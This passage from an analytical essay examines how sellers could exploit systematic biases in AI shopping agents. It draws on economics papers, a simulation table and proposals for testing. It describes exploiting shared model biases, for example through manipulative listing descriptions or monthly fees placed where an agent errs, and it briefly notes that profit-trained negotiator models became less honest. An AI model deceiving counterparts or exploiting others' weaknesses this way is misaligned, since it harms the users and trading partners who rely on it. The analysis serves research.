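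This changes who is exposed to exploiters. The most exposed people tend to be those with unusual or extreme weaknesses that somebody happens to discover, but an exploiter of AI agents would gain more from a slight, very common inconsistency than from a glaring one in a model that hardly anyone uses.

However, copies of a model share its habits but not their users' preferences. If Mr. S. told his agent to follow his circular ranking of jobs, an exploiter would have to discover that ranking from scratch and could use it on nobody else. Searching for money pumps that depend on a user's incoherence therefore remains unprofitable. The money pumps worth finding come from the model, for example if it changes its exchange rates when somebody rewords the task.

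### What holds exploiters back

When a developer fixes a weakness in an agent, the fix reaches every copy at once. The developer has the same tools for finding weaknesses as the exploiter, and often better access. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated highly severe. A developer could search a shopping agent for biases in the same way. But a bias is harder to remove than a faulty line of code, as the repeated ring attacks on KataGo suggest. Nagaraj and Lee make the related point that monitoring has to keep up with attackers as their abilities grow, while taking a dangerous power away from the agent protects it permanently.

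Agents can also warn each other about sellers. Meta could compare what Muse pays one seller with what it pays elsewhere, and tell every Muse to avoid a seller that overcharges. Suppose the seller with 250 trades a day also makes an ordinary profit of $5 on each. Thirty days of exploitation bring in $11,250, and the seller would lose that much in nine days without Muse's business. This deters the seller only if it can't reopen under another name and Meta wants to act. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. If the fee is a share of the price, Meta earns a little more whenever Muse overpays.

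Most sellers also gain more from customers who return. Stripe's economist says people who shop through agents seem to be coming back, and a shop that overcharges them may lose that repeat business if somebody notices. Most trades also leave both sides better off. In Anthropic's staff market, which the company says it did not make especially adversarial, 46% of participants said they would pay for an agent like the one that traded for them.

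For now, agents lose more through their own errors than through exploitation. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that Visa sent 22 shopping agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many of the agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask. Buying one user a $600 television that doesn't work with their game console is a worse loss than overcharging 400 users $1.50 each, because those users still get what they wanted.

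### Forecasts of agent markets

Forecasts of the market's size by 2030 range from a tiny fraction of $5 trillion to $5 trillion, so they are little help in predicting how many exploiters it will attract. Economists' work on what would happen inside such a market is more useful, though they disagree.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) gives the most pessimistic account. Affonso argues that people's biases vary, so a trick that works on one person fails on another, whereas an agent that many people use has the same bias every time and becomes "a single predictable target". Sellers can find that bias just by varying their listings and keeping whatever sells.

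He tested this in a simulation of six sellers, a shopping platform and an agent that chose by a formula. The agent cared about quality and price, but also favored products near the top of the list, products with badges and products with manipulative descriptions. The platform could rank products by quality or by how much sellers paid it. Both sides learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds. Consumer surplus here is the quality of the chosen product minus its price:

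| Who learned | Consumer surplus | Change from the fair market |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (fair market) | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Sellers and platform | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When only the sellers learned, consumers gained. The platform still ranked products by quality, and the sellers with the best products had the highest margins, so they could spend the most on persuasive descriptions. The agent's bias towards such descriptions therefore led it to good products. Sellers did harm only when the platform let payments alone decide the ranking. So the number of skilled exploiters among sellers mattered less in this market than how the platform, a single company, controlled the menu, much as in the ten-dish model.

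Affonso took the size of the biases from tests of real models, but no language model took part. The agent also never improved over the 20,000 rounds, so the results don't account for a developer fixing it.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) is more hopeful about biased agents. It points out that when agents make the purchases, their systematic distortions change the demand that sellers face, which can leave consumers better off even after counting the agents' mistakes. Suppose a gadget costs its only maker $4 and is worth $10 to each user. The maker charges $10, so the users gain nothing. If every agent refused to pay more than $7, the maker would earn the most by selling at $7, and each user would gain $3. If only one agent refused, the maker would keep charging $10 and that agent's user would go without a gadget. Millions of copies of the agent could force the price down, so the copying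 that attracts exploiters also gives agents bargaining power.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models an agent that always picks the best product for its user, and a more limited AI assistant that leaves the final choice to the consumer. With one selection of products on the platform, the assistant always benefits consumers overall at the platform's expense, but with another it can raise the platform's profit and leave consumers worse off. Consumers can lose this way without anyone exploiting a mistake, because prices adjust to the assistant.

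*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) uses an artificial market with two sellers to question how developers test these agents. For example, an agent might pick the cheaper of two offers 95% of the time and make all its errors when part of the price is a monthly fee. A tester who draws offers at random would be satisfied with that accuracy. But sellers who know about the weakness would put a monthly fee on everything, and the agent's error rate would climb far above 5%.

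### Would a loss change more than the shopping?

Suppose exploiters do become common and agents lose money to them. Coherence theorists expect this to make agents more coherent in general, but an agent that overpays today runs on the same model tomorrow. The loss has to reach the model somehow, and it can stop short of that:

- The agent can record it. Dots keep memories, and one of them could note that a certain shop overcharges, which would help that Dot's user and change nothing else.
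- The provider can add a rule, such as comparing three shops before buying. Every copy then shops more carefully, with the same underlying preferences as before.
- The developer can train the model on records of past purchases. Only this could change what the model prefers outside the shop.

Training is the most expensive of these remedies and has the highest risk of side effects. A company that wants its agent to stop overpaying for bundles will probably try a rule first. A market full of agents would contain the scheming rivals that *Agency and Coherence* describes, but the model still learns in isolation from them unless the developer feeds the agent's losses back into training.

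Direct evidence on carry-over in AI systems is missing, and the nearest results concern narrower transfers. The benefit of Dragonevskiy's penalty carried over to new factual claims, but he penalized the inconsistency itself, which a market doesn't do. Liu and colleagues' trained buyer kept its skill against an unfamiliar seller, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues' profit-trained negotiators became less honest. Training on money can evidently change more than the prices an agent pays, though not necessarily towards coherence. People did apply the lesson of a money pump to other choices, but a person remembers losing money without being retrained.

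Researchers could test whether being exploited makes a model more consistent in general. They would start with a model that has known inconsistencies, both in shopping and in unrelated matters such as which of two charities to support. One copy would train on purchases from a seller that adapts to exploit it, and another on the same number of purchases from a seller that ignores its weaknesses. If only the first copy became more consistent about charities, exploitation would have changed its general preferences. If both improved equally, practice at buying would explain the change. If neither did, any gains in consistency would be limited to shopping.
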